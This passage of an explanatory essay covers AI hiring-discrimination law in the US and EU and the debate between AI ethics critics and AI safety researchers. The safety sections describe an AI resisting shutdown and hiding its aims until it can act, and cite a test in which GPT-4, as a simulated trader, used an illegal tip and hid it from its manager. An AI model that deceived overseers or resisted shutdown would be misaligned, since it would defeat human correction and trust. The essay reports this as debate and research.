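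The auditor reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, so that the results for Black women, for example, appear separately. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone who sues under another law.

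Counting scores above the median can make a tool look better than it is. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. About 54% of the higher-scoring group and 46% of the other will be above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, it will interview about 6% of the first group and 4% of the second, a ratio of 0.66. The published ratio would pass the four-fifths rule even though the employer's selections would fail it.

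An audit may pool data from several employers, which can hide failures in particular jobs, as the pymetrics records showed. The auditor also does not have to check whether a tool predicts job performance.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcing Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law, covering the two years to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one potential violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

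The 17 cases are potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to give a reliable rate for the city. But the law also makes violations hard to find. It applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist human discretion, and employers initially decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. If an employer posts nothing, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it has broken the law, has decided that the law does not apply or uses no such tool. According to a statement from the Comptroller's office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants are often unaware that AI has screened them, so few are in a position to complain. Employers with bad results also have the most reason to stay silent, so the published audits are a poor sample of the tools in use.

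### The federal government abandons disparate impact

The EEOC supported Mobley early in the case and cited its own guidance on AI and adverse impact. It later deleted that guidance. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

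The federal government's personnel office deleted references to the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, from its own regulations effective 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis. That October, the EEOC voted to rescind guidance on screening applicants by criminal record, according to *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026).

The government will also have less information about race at work. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the sex and race of their workers in ten broad job categories. In July, the EEOC proposed ending this requirement, arguing that the data were unnecessary for enforcement and that collecting them might even promote discrimination (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). On 8 December 2026, it voted 2–1 to end the requirement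 (NPR, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). The reports helped the agency identify employers worth investigating, but they could not be used to calculate an impact ratio for a screening tool because they count employees, not applicants.

### The June 2026 memo and its critics

The government sets out its legal reasoning in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote for the EEOC. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination. The opinion starts from the premise that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. The lawyers reason that almost every hiring requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer who fears a lawsuit has a reason to adjust its decisions until the racial proportions look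 right. The government may not discriminate by race itself, and they argue that it may not push employers to do so either.

The city of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009, in Ricci v. DeStefano.

To keep Title VII constitutional, the Office of Legal Counsel would treat a disparity only as evidence of possible intentional discrimination. It would limit claims in three ways.

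| | Existing law, as civil rights groups describe it | The June 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer's defence** | Shows that the practice is job-related and a business necessity | Shows that the practice is reasonable or helpful; tests are presumptively job-related |
| **Cause of the gap** | Plaintiff connects a significant gap to the practice | Plaintiff proves that this practice, and nothing else, caused the gap |
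| **Alternative** | Plaintiff may still win by showing a less harmful practice that meets the employer's needs | Plaintiff must always show one, equally effective and no more costly |

The difference could decide many cases about hiring software. Suppose a firm screens applicants with online games and fails the four-fifths rule for Black applicants. Under existing law, the firm would have to show that the games are job-related. Under the opinion, it could probably call them an aptitude test, and the plaintiff would have to show that using them was irrational. The opinion also criticizes the detailed validation studies in the Uniform Guidelines, which list 34 essential items of documentation for showing that scores predict performance. Narayanan complained that vendors rarely let outsiders check such predictions, and under the opinion employers would have even less reason to ask for evidence.

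The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the “Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability”* (2026) disputes the opinion. It points out that a statistical gap alone has never been enough for liability, because an employer can justify the practice that produces it. Removing an unjustified barrier, such as a credit check for a job unrelated to money, also helps white applicants with poor credit. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII and put the burden of justification on employers, so only Congress or the courts can change the rule.

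The critics have the better argument under current law. In Griggs, the Supreme Court found a violation even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that intent was a serious possibility, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. But the Court said that Congress cared about the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motives behind them. Reading "business necessity" to cover anything helpful also strains the phrase. The worry about incentives is reasonable, but the New Haven case shows that courts already punish employers who respond to a racial gap in test results by discarding the results.

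The Supreme Court may still adopt the government's view. In 2026, in Louisiana v. Callais, it narrowed the Voting Rights Act's similar rule on discriminatory results, and the Justice Department's opinion relies heavily on that decision. For now, the opinion guides federal agencies but does not amend Title VII or end private and state claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. It expressly does not address age discrimination, so it does not undermine the age claim against Workday.

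### Whether fixing a model is itself discrimination

An employer that wants to fix a racial gap in its software's results usually needs data on race. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race. The dispute is over whether employers may use race data while building a model that will then apply the same rule to everyone.

Suppose a developer trains two models that predict job performance equally well, one with an impact ratio of 0.65 and the other 0.85, and picks the second because of its ratio. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that this choice need not discriminate against white applicants. Many scholars had assumed that it did and tried to justify it as affirmative action, which must meet a demanding legal test. Kim reasons that because developers choose the label, the data and the inputs, there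 is no neutral original model whose results anyone is entitled to. She argues that a court should therefore ask whether a particular use of race treats anyone worse because of race, and require a special justification only if it does.

The Office of Legal Counsel takes nearly the opposite position, that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, because the group whose share falls loses out on account of race. On this view, the developer who picked the second model for its ratio may have broken the law, while one who picked it because it ran faster has not.

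This position is hard to reconcile with the opinion's own test for disparate impact. An employer that refuses an equally effective alternative with a smaller racial gap gives a court grounds to infer discrimination. But if the employer adopts the alternative because of the smaller gap, it has acted to change the racial balance, so it seems to risk liability either way.

Kim's approach avoids that problem and fits the way developers work, since they compare many models before choosing one. But it needs a limit, because a developer who tries hundreds of models until the shares of each race match a target has produced something close to a quota, even if the final model never uses race. A reasonable limit would allow developers to remove a bad label or an irrelevant input, or to choose between models of similar accuracy, but not to train towards fixed racial proportions.

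On 29 June 2026 the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, which had allowed some race-conscious responses to an adverse impact. Employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). The Justice Department's June opinion also makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing screening tools for bias, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports. An employer that stops testing avoids creating evidence that it knew about a gap, but also loses its best chance of finding one.

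### Colorado and other states

States can go further than the federal government, but Colorado has pulled back. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and carry out yearly impact assessments. On 14 May 2026, before those duties took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops both. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the original law, told CBS News that it had been "pretty aggressive".

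Colorado's new AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers software that materially influences important decisions about people, and requires companies to disclose its use and keep records. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to these decisions, and the records could help people who sue under it.

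Other states disagree about whether discriminatory effects are illegal without intent. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. Under a Texas law that took effect the same day, discrimination requires intent, and a disparate impact does not prove intent. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. They also let a court consider whether an employer tested for bias and what it did about the results, which gives employers there a reason to run the tests that the federal opinion may discourage.

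### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act requires more of the work to be done before a system is used. It classes as high-risk most software for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits, as well as many police uses. Before selling such a system, its provider must assess the risks, check the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document how the system works, and design it to keep automatic logs and allow human oversight. Employers and agencies that use the system must assign trained people to oversee it and must tell the people affected that it is being used. Public bodies and lenders must also assess its likely effects on fundamental rights.

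The Act allows developers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. That settles part of the question on which Kim and the Office of Legal Counsel disagree, although European discrimination law still limits how developers may use the result. The Act sets no required impact ratio or error rate. In most of these areas, providers assess their own compliance, and much of the documentation goes to regulators on request, not to the public.

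None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and benefits, but the EU agreed in May to delay them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Until then, Europeans who suspect that a hiring or welfare model is biased have to rely on older data protection and discrimination law, the kind of law the Dutch regulator used to condemn the childcare benefits model.

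## The argument between critics of present harms and AI safety researchers

The laws on hiring and welfare software deal with systems that people already use. By contrast, in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with disasters that could end civilisation, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. More than 2,000 people signed within three days, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

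The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and the paper's four listed authors publicly objected. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, welcomed a few of the proposals, such as ways to tell synthetic media from real, but thought that fearmongering overshadowed them. They and other critics make four claims that are easy to confuse but logically independent: that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI harms today, that it flatters AI companies by exaggerating the power of their products, that it rests on an ideology with roots in eugenics, and that the people AI harms have no say in what "safety" means.

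### The case for worrying about extinction

In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, Olle Häggström (2026), a mathematician who places his own work mainly on the safety side, argues that the conflict comes mostly from misunderstandings. Häggström (2024), a draft of the same chapter, gives his reasons for taking extinction seriously at length.

He argues that engineers can in principle build a machine far better than people at the skills needed to seize power, because evolution produced human intelligence through a crude search that is unlikely to have found the best possible design. Such a machine may arrive soon. Unless its developers give it goals that fit human welfare, it may pursue other goals at our expense.

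Two theses support that last step. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so greater intelligence would not necessarily make a machine kinder. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, an agent with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and acquires resources, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off. It would also have a reason to hide its aims until it was strong enough to act on them, so safety tests might not reveal the problem.

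Häggström accepts that nobody has proved this as one proves a theorem. The weakest step is probably the one about goals. He says only a minuscule fraction of possible goals put human welfare first, but developers do not draw goals at random. They train models on human writing and judgements. The argument depends mainly on how far that training would shape the goals of a much more capable system, and he thinks no laboratory has a convincing plan for getting those goals right.

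The severity argument holds even if the probability of extinction is low. If AI had a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths, without counting future generations. Critics can fairly reply that the 1% does not come from any dataset. Extinction is also irreversible, whereas a city can withdraw a welfare model and a state can pay compensation. But present harms can also be irreversible for an individual, as they were for Omega Young, who won her appeal in Indiana the day after she died.

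Häggström also considers the risks urgent because AI is progressing quickly. A well-known 2020 forecast put transformative AI about three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates were under ten years, so he wants to stop calling these risks "long-term". Critics often think the technology is much less capable. In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls that cannot reason. That comparison is hard to sustain now that models solve open problems in mathematics. Mathematical ability does not show that a model would seek power, but it removes one reason for dismissing the possibility.

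Häggström describes the extreme risk as one that strikes everybody equally, but disasters short of extinction would harm some people more than others. If someone used AI to start an epidemic or shut down payment systems for a month, people without savings or a doctor would suffer most, and many of them are already waiting on benefits offices. Anyone persuaded by Gandy's account of how disadvantages accumulate has a reason to care about future disasters as well as present harms.

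### Attention and motives

The word "distraction" can refer to an intention or an effect. Hanna and Bender make a claim about intentions when they write that corporate laboratories use talk of existential risk to misdirect regulators. Their example is the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023, which they call toothless. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* is mainly about effects. It argues that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual task, gives governments an excuse for inaction on the systems people have now.

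These claims need different evidence, because an executive who tries to distract people may fail, and a sincere scientist may distract them without meaning to. Internal emails might show that an executive hoped to shift attention, but only budgets, hearings and enforcement records could show that attention shifted.

Häggström points out that alarm about extinction could either reduce or increase the resources for work on discrimination. Suppose a regulator has 20 investigators, all working on discrimination. If it moves five to the most advanced models, discrimination work loses a quarter of its staff. But if the alarm persuades legislators to pay for 30 investigators, and five work on advanced models, 25 are left for discrimination, five more than before. The early studies he cites found no sign of the loss that critics expected, though he calls them inconclusive.

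Häggström also looked for safety researchers telling ethicists to be quiet, and found few. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who considers superintelligence a more serious threat than discrimination, added that discrimination needs urgent attention. Häggström treats this asymmetry as a point in his side's favour. It may be weaker evidence than he suggests, since people who already have the attention of presidents and newspapers have little reason to ask others to be quiet.

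Critics continued to make this complaint after the letter. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) were dismayed that Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime advocate for workers, had hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI. When Sanders complained that senators had never seriously discussed the danger, Bender replied that the Senate had devoted one of its nine AI forums entirely to it. Her correction is fair, but it also means that the other eight forums were left for other issues.

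Even if the critics are right that present harms lose attention, whether the loss is justified depends on how large the future risk is. Margaret Mitchell, another "Stochastic Parrots" author, told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms is a privilege some people do not have. That is a strong reason not to ignore them, but it is not evidence about the probability of a catastrophe.

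### Whether fear is good for business

In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender argues that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia hold nearly the same position. Both think that AI is a single thing, that it is imminent and inevitable, and that it will be immensely powerful. They disagree only about whether the outcome will be good or bad. Warning that a product could kill everyone also advertises how powerful it is.

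Häggström concedes part of this. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk and then kept racing. But the charge is much weaker against people who want development to stop. The pause letter asked companies to give up half a year of work on their most valuable products, and people who thought AI was inevitable would not have asked for that. Hanna's example of the overlap between doomers and the industry was Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario with an ending in which everyone dies. She placed him at OpenAI, but he had left the company in 2024 and become one of its public critics.

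A warning about AI can be correct even if the company issuing it profits from it, just as locksmiths profit from the fear of burglary, which is a real risk. A financial interest is a good reason to want evidence from someone else, so it matters that Hinton and Bengio, who do not run AI companies, share the concern.

Bender and Hanna also question the sincerity of people who say they worry about humanity's future. In *The AI Con*, as quoted in Eye magazine, they write that such people ought to be working as hard as possible for decarbonisation. The writer Ozy Brennan's reply to Torres also applies here. Longtermists put the chance of extinction from climate change at perhaps one in a thousand, and the chance from AI higher. Those numbers may be wrong, but someone who believed them would behave much as longtermists do.

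### TESCREAL and the charge of eugenics

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the ideology charge in a 2024 paper. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres explains that transhumanists want to re-engineer human beings into something superior, and that the next three movements are variations on that aim. Rationalists try to reason better, and effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks there could be 10^58 such people, most of them digital. According to Torres, longtermists pioneered AI safety research to secure that future.

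The link to eugenics is partly historical. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres also points to later attitudes, such as those in an old email in which Bostrom wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised for using a racial slur in the email but, according to Torres, did not withdraw the claim. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, concludes that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups.

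Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Torres confuses sharing the premises of a debate with holding the same beliefs. Republicans and Democrats both assume that voters should choose their leaders, yet they disagree about much else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI research paused indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delay costs lives, likewise share assumptions about how strange the future will be. Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements as a TESCREAList. By that definition, someone who buys malaria nets through an effective altruist charity and expects superhuman AI would qualify, whatever they thought about race or space colonies.

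Häggström replies as a safety researcher who has used longtermist arguments himself. He still thinks those arguments are valid, but says the case for AI safety does not need them because the people at risk include everyone alive today. He accuses Gebru and Torres of "grievance archaeology" and of quoting Hinton's comparison but leaving out the part about confronting discrimination urgently.

The origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton founded eugenics and also developed correlation, the statistic The Markup used to measure how heavily PredPol's predictions fell on Black neighbourhoods. His role in eugenics is no reason to reject The Markup's figures. Similarly, a machine that escaped human control would be equally dangerous whatever the prejudices of the first person to worry about it.

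Ancestry can still matter to other questions. Estimates of extinction risk rest heavily on judgement, and people who share friends, funders and assumptions may make the same mistakes. It also matters what a laboratory's founders mean when they promise to benefit "humanity". Torres, in *TESCREAL*, presents the framework mainly as a historical account of why companies are racing to build AGI, and that account could be right even if AGI turned out to be safe.

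Häggström makes a similar mistake about the critics. After finding their counterarguments weak, he suggests that their attachment to identity politics makes it hard for them to take seriously a danger that would kill the privileged and the marginalised alike. He labels this speculation, but it doesn't answer their arguments any more than bringing up eugenics answers his.

Gebru and Torres's best argument, as Jaiswal (2025) summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is that engineers cannot design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody has specified what it should and should not be used for. This argument does not depend on the paper's historical claims. Gebru and Torres therefore urge developers to build systems with a well-defined purpose. Many AI safety researchers could accept the premise, since they also doubt that existing tests can establish that a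 general-purpose model is safe.

### Who gets a say

The fourth claim holds even if the safety researchers are right about everything else. Gebru and colleagues want a voice for immigrants whom governments monitor at "digital border walls", workers traumatised by filtering a model's output, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. If AI might kill everyone, everyone has a stake in how much risk to run, so taking extinction seriously strengthens the case for wider participation.

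In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson object to how researchers had begun to set priorities. They note that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current products. They call the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argue that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies software together with the people and institutions around it, can limit the present and future dangers of advanced AI.

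However, consulting people does not guarantee that they will influence the decision. Amsterdam consulted its welfare recipients and still ran the pilot they had asked it to cancel. The critics are also not elected representatives of the people they name, some of whom may fear an engineered epidemic more than a biased hiring tool.

### Attempts at a common account

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that separating work on present AI problems from work on future ones was a mistake, because the problems are connected. The rules and institutions that governments build for today's systems will shape how they handle later ones.

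Safety researchers had tended to describe an accident as a system departing from its designer's intent. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe examined real incidents and found that this description captured some of what had gone wrong, but that a full explanation also had to include the organisations and people around the software.

The hospital score that predicted costs instead of illness shows what each side can contribute. A safety researcher would recognise that a capable system had optimised a badly chosen objective. A critical scholar would ask why hospitals spent less on equally sick Black patients, and who had decided that the programme was for saving money. Changing what the score predicted required both kinds of analysis.

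The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects the two concerns in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), which distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, from an accumulative one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. On this view, a benefits scandal that destroys trust in government, or a flood of fabricated news, would be part of the existential risk. But almost any harm could be said to weaken society, so to set priorities with this idea, researchers would need to show which harms reduce a society's capacity to recover, and by how much.

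Another approach is to redefine the field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), by Bálint Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, argues that equating safety with extinction excludes researchers who work on practical faults in existing systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers a simpler definition, under which AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This would include work on a biased bail score. The paper notes that the definition fits badly with the habit of defining the field by catastrophe and with the increasingly popular idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. The broad usage has a precedent in government. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) points out that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as a matter of safety.

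Giving the two groups a shared name might achieve little. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, warn against a polite arrangement in which one group handles fairness, the other handles alignment (giving a system the right goals), and nobody studies how the two interact. They prefer that the groups look for problems both need to solve, such as poor transparency and weak governance, and openly state what they cannot agree on. They suggest debates between opponents, joint attempts to make systems fail, and jointly designed evaluations.

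Some critics reject the idea of a "schism" between AI ethics and AI safety. An essay that OODA Loop reposted calls all such talk ahistorical. If the two were never one field, they cannot be reunited, but they could still cooperate on a particular law, which needs only a shared demand. Häggström proposes such an alliance against "accelerationists", who want companies to develop AI with as little regulation as possible.

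### Evidence, authority and abolition

Cooperation is hardest where the two groups disagree about what counts as evidence. Hanna and Bender want policy to rest on peer-reviewed research into harms people have suffered, and they dismiss many company reports as junk science because outsiders cannot see the training data. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* adds that longer-range forecasts involve more unknowns, which makes planning around them impractical.

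The complaint about secrecy is sound, and Narayanan made a similar one about hiring vendors. But counting only past harms would exclude warnings about any disaster that has never happened. A plausible story isn't enough either, because that standard would admit anything, so safety researchers look for early signs in tests. Häggström cites a much-discussed experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a simulated stock trader, used an illegal tip and then concealed it from its manager. A single test like this shows that a model can deceive, but it doesn't show that the model will do so on a scale that matters.

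Bender and Hanna would object to the phrase "a model can deceive". They describe AI agents (systems that act on their own over long periods) as text generators that people have connected to other software, and they think that talk of autonomous machines hides the people responsible. They are right about responsibility, but researchers still have to study how the machines behave.

The two sides also disagree about who should have authority over AI. Sanders and his panel wanted an international treaty like those on nuclear weapons. Bender thinks the comparison fails because those treaties bind governments over their own weapons, while an AI treaty would commit them to regulating private companies. That difference is real, though states already make treaties about what private firms may emit or sell. The critics' deeper worry is that such a treaty would leave decisions to officials and a few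 technical experts, some of whom have worked for the companies.

The two groups disagree most over whether a system should exist at all. Gebru and Torres want developers to build narrow, well-defined systems instead of AGI, but many critics want courts to stop using COMPAS, which is already narrow and well defined. A narrow system can be tested, but its purpose can still be unjust. Alignment has the same limit, since a perfectly obedient AI would have helped Dutch officials in 2014 reclaim whole benefits over small errors even more efficiently than they did.

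Some safety researchers and some critics now agree that companies should not build superintelligence, or should not build it yet, but this agreement may not last. Häggström wants to slow down because nobody knows how to align such a system, so a reliable alignment method would remove his main objection. According to Häggström, Torres regards superintelligence as an inherently Western and colonial project and would oppose it even if it did exactly what its makers wanted.

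## Evidence on whether the two concerns compete

Häggström's regulator might lose investigators to extinction work, or it might gain new ones. The most useful evidence on which happens in practice would be budgets and staff numbers over several years, but researchers have mostly studied things that are easier to count, such as co-authorship and survey answers. Official documents also help, because they state what governments want a new institute or rule to cover.

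### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that dealt with AI safety or AI ethics. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp. The two camps are similar in size, so if researchers had chosen their co-authors at random, the share would have been about half.

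The result depends on how they sorted the papers. They first searched the papers for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "disparate impact" and "facial recognition". In a test on papers labelled by hand, this search had a false positive rate of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore had a language model read each title and abstract and discard irrelevant papers. Two human checkers each agreed with more than 90% of the model's decisions in a sample of 120.

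The second step removed most of the irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined how each paper was classified. Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as safety, those that matched only ethics keywords counted as ethics, and the remaining 9.5% counted as mixed. "Explainability" is on the safety list, so a paper about explaining loan refusals to applicants might count as safety research.

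A bigger problem is that Roytburg and Miller classified people by the keywords in their papers. If two people write several papers about jailbreaking, always together, those papers get both of them classified as safety researchers and also count as collaboration within the safety camp. The method therefore creates some of the separation it measures. The researchers checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this cannot correct for the problem, because shuffling also breaks the connection between people's labels and their joint papers. A better test would classify each member of a pair by the papers they wrote without the other.

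Roytburg and Miller describe most collaborations as between people "exclusively focused" on one field. But 51% of the 4,564 authors they analysed, all with at least two papers, had a mixed record. Someone with a pure safety record cannot have written a paper with someone with a pure ethics record, because the shared paper's keywords count for both. The 83.1% figure must therefore depend on how the researchers assigned people with mixed records to a field.

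The study's other well-known figure is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. The detailed results count authors instead of papers, and show that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship paths between the camps. When the camp labels were shuffled at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people write a great many papers, and it is little evidence of a divide.

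The distances between researchers are better evidence. Five or fewer steps of co-authorship connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random, so the two groups are modestly separated. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers is only 15.0%, which means that by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

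Even a complete separation between the fields would not show that they compete. Cardiologists and dentists seldom write papers together, but that is not evidence that they compete for patients.

### What the two fields work on

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh avoided the keyword problem by sorting papers according to their source. The October 2026 revision of their study covers 3,555 papers. The 1,775 ethics papers come from the field's two main conferences, and the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Sorting by source leads to different errors, since a paper on jailbreaking counts as ethics if it appeared at an ethics conference.

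They distinguish four ways in which a paper can treat the other field.

| Mode | What the paper does | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Radical confrontation** | Discusses the other field's positions in order to reject them | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| **Disengagement** | Neither discusses the other field's positions nor connects the two sets of concerns | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| **Compartmentalised coexistence** | Puts the two sets of concerns together without discussing the disagreements | 1.4% | 2.7% |
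| **Critical bridging** | Discusses the disagreements and looks for joint work | 1.2% | 2.1% |

A language model assigned the papers to these groups, and the researchers checked 272 of its decisions. Their initial agreement with the model on the two scores that determine the mode was 0.48 and 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own judgements, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

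Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores cannot detect a refusal. An engineer who studies the internal circuits of a language model, for example, has little reason to discuss bail. The 95% figure mainly shows that researchers specialise. Only 32 papers in the collection, fewer than 1%, attack the other field, so the quarrel is much rarer in research than its public prominence suggests. Ethics papers are over four times as likely as safety papers to make such attacks. Häggström noticed a similar asymmetry, though it does not show which side is right.

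AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study models that nobody can explain, benchmarks that do not measure what people think they measure, weak governance and malicious use. Both also look for ways to learn what people value and to make software act on those values. Other topics belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers study the effects of face recognition and people who cannot appeal an automated decision. Safety researchers study hidden backdoors, AI systems that collude, and models whose stated reasoning differs from how they reached an answer.

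Bridging papers, which connect the fields, mostly discuss values and governance and leave out engineering. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with about 20% of the disengaged ones. Papers outside the disengaged group dealt with discrimination and related harms as a risk more often than disengaged papers did (42% to 50%, depending on the mode, compared with 35%), but dealt with methods for making systems fairer less often (18% to 25%, compared with 30%). These last differences could be due to chance.

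The most direct competition in this material is between two safeguards, reducing toxicity and preventing bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier work which found that methods for making a language model less toxic can bias it against marginalised groups. This could happen if, for instance, a filter mistakes a dialect for abuse. Engineers can measure this kind of conflict by testing the same model for both toxicity and bias, which makes it easier to resolve than an argument about whose concerns deserve more attention.

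### Whether alarming headlines displace other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on the public in three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated AI's possible effects.

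The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with reading nothing.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms, if they occur (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

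\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and, in the first study, about present harms too. Participants in the third study thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

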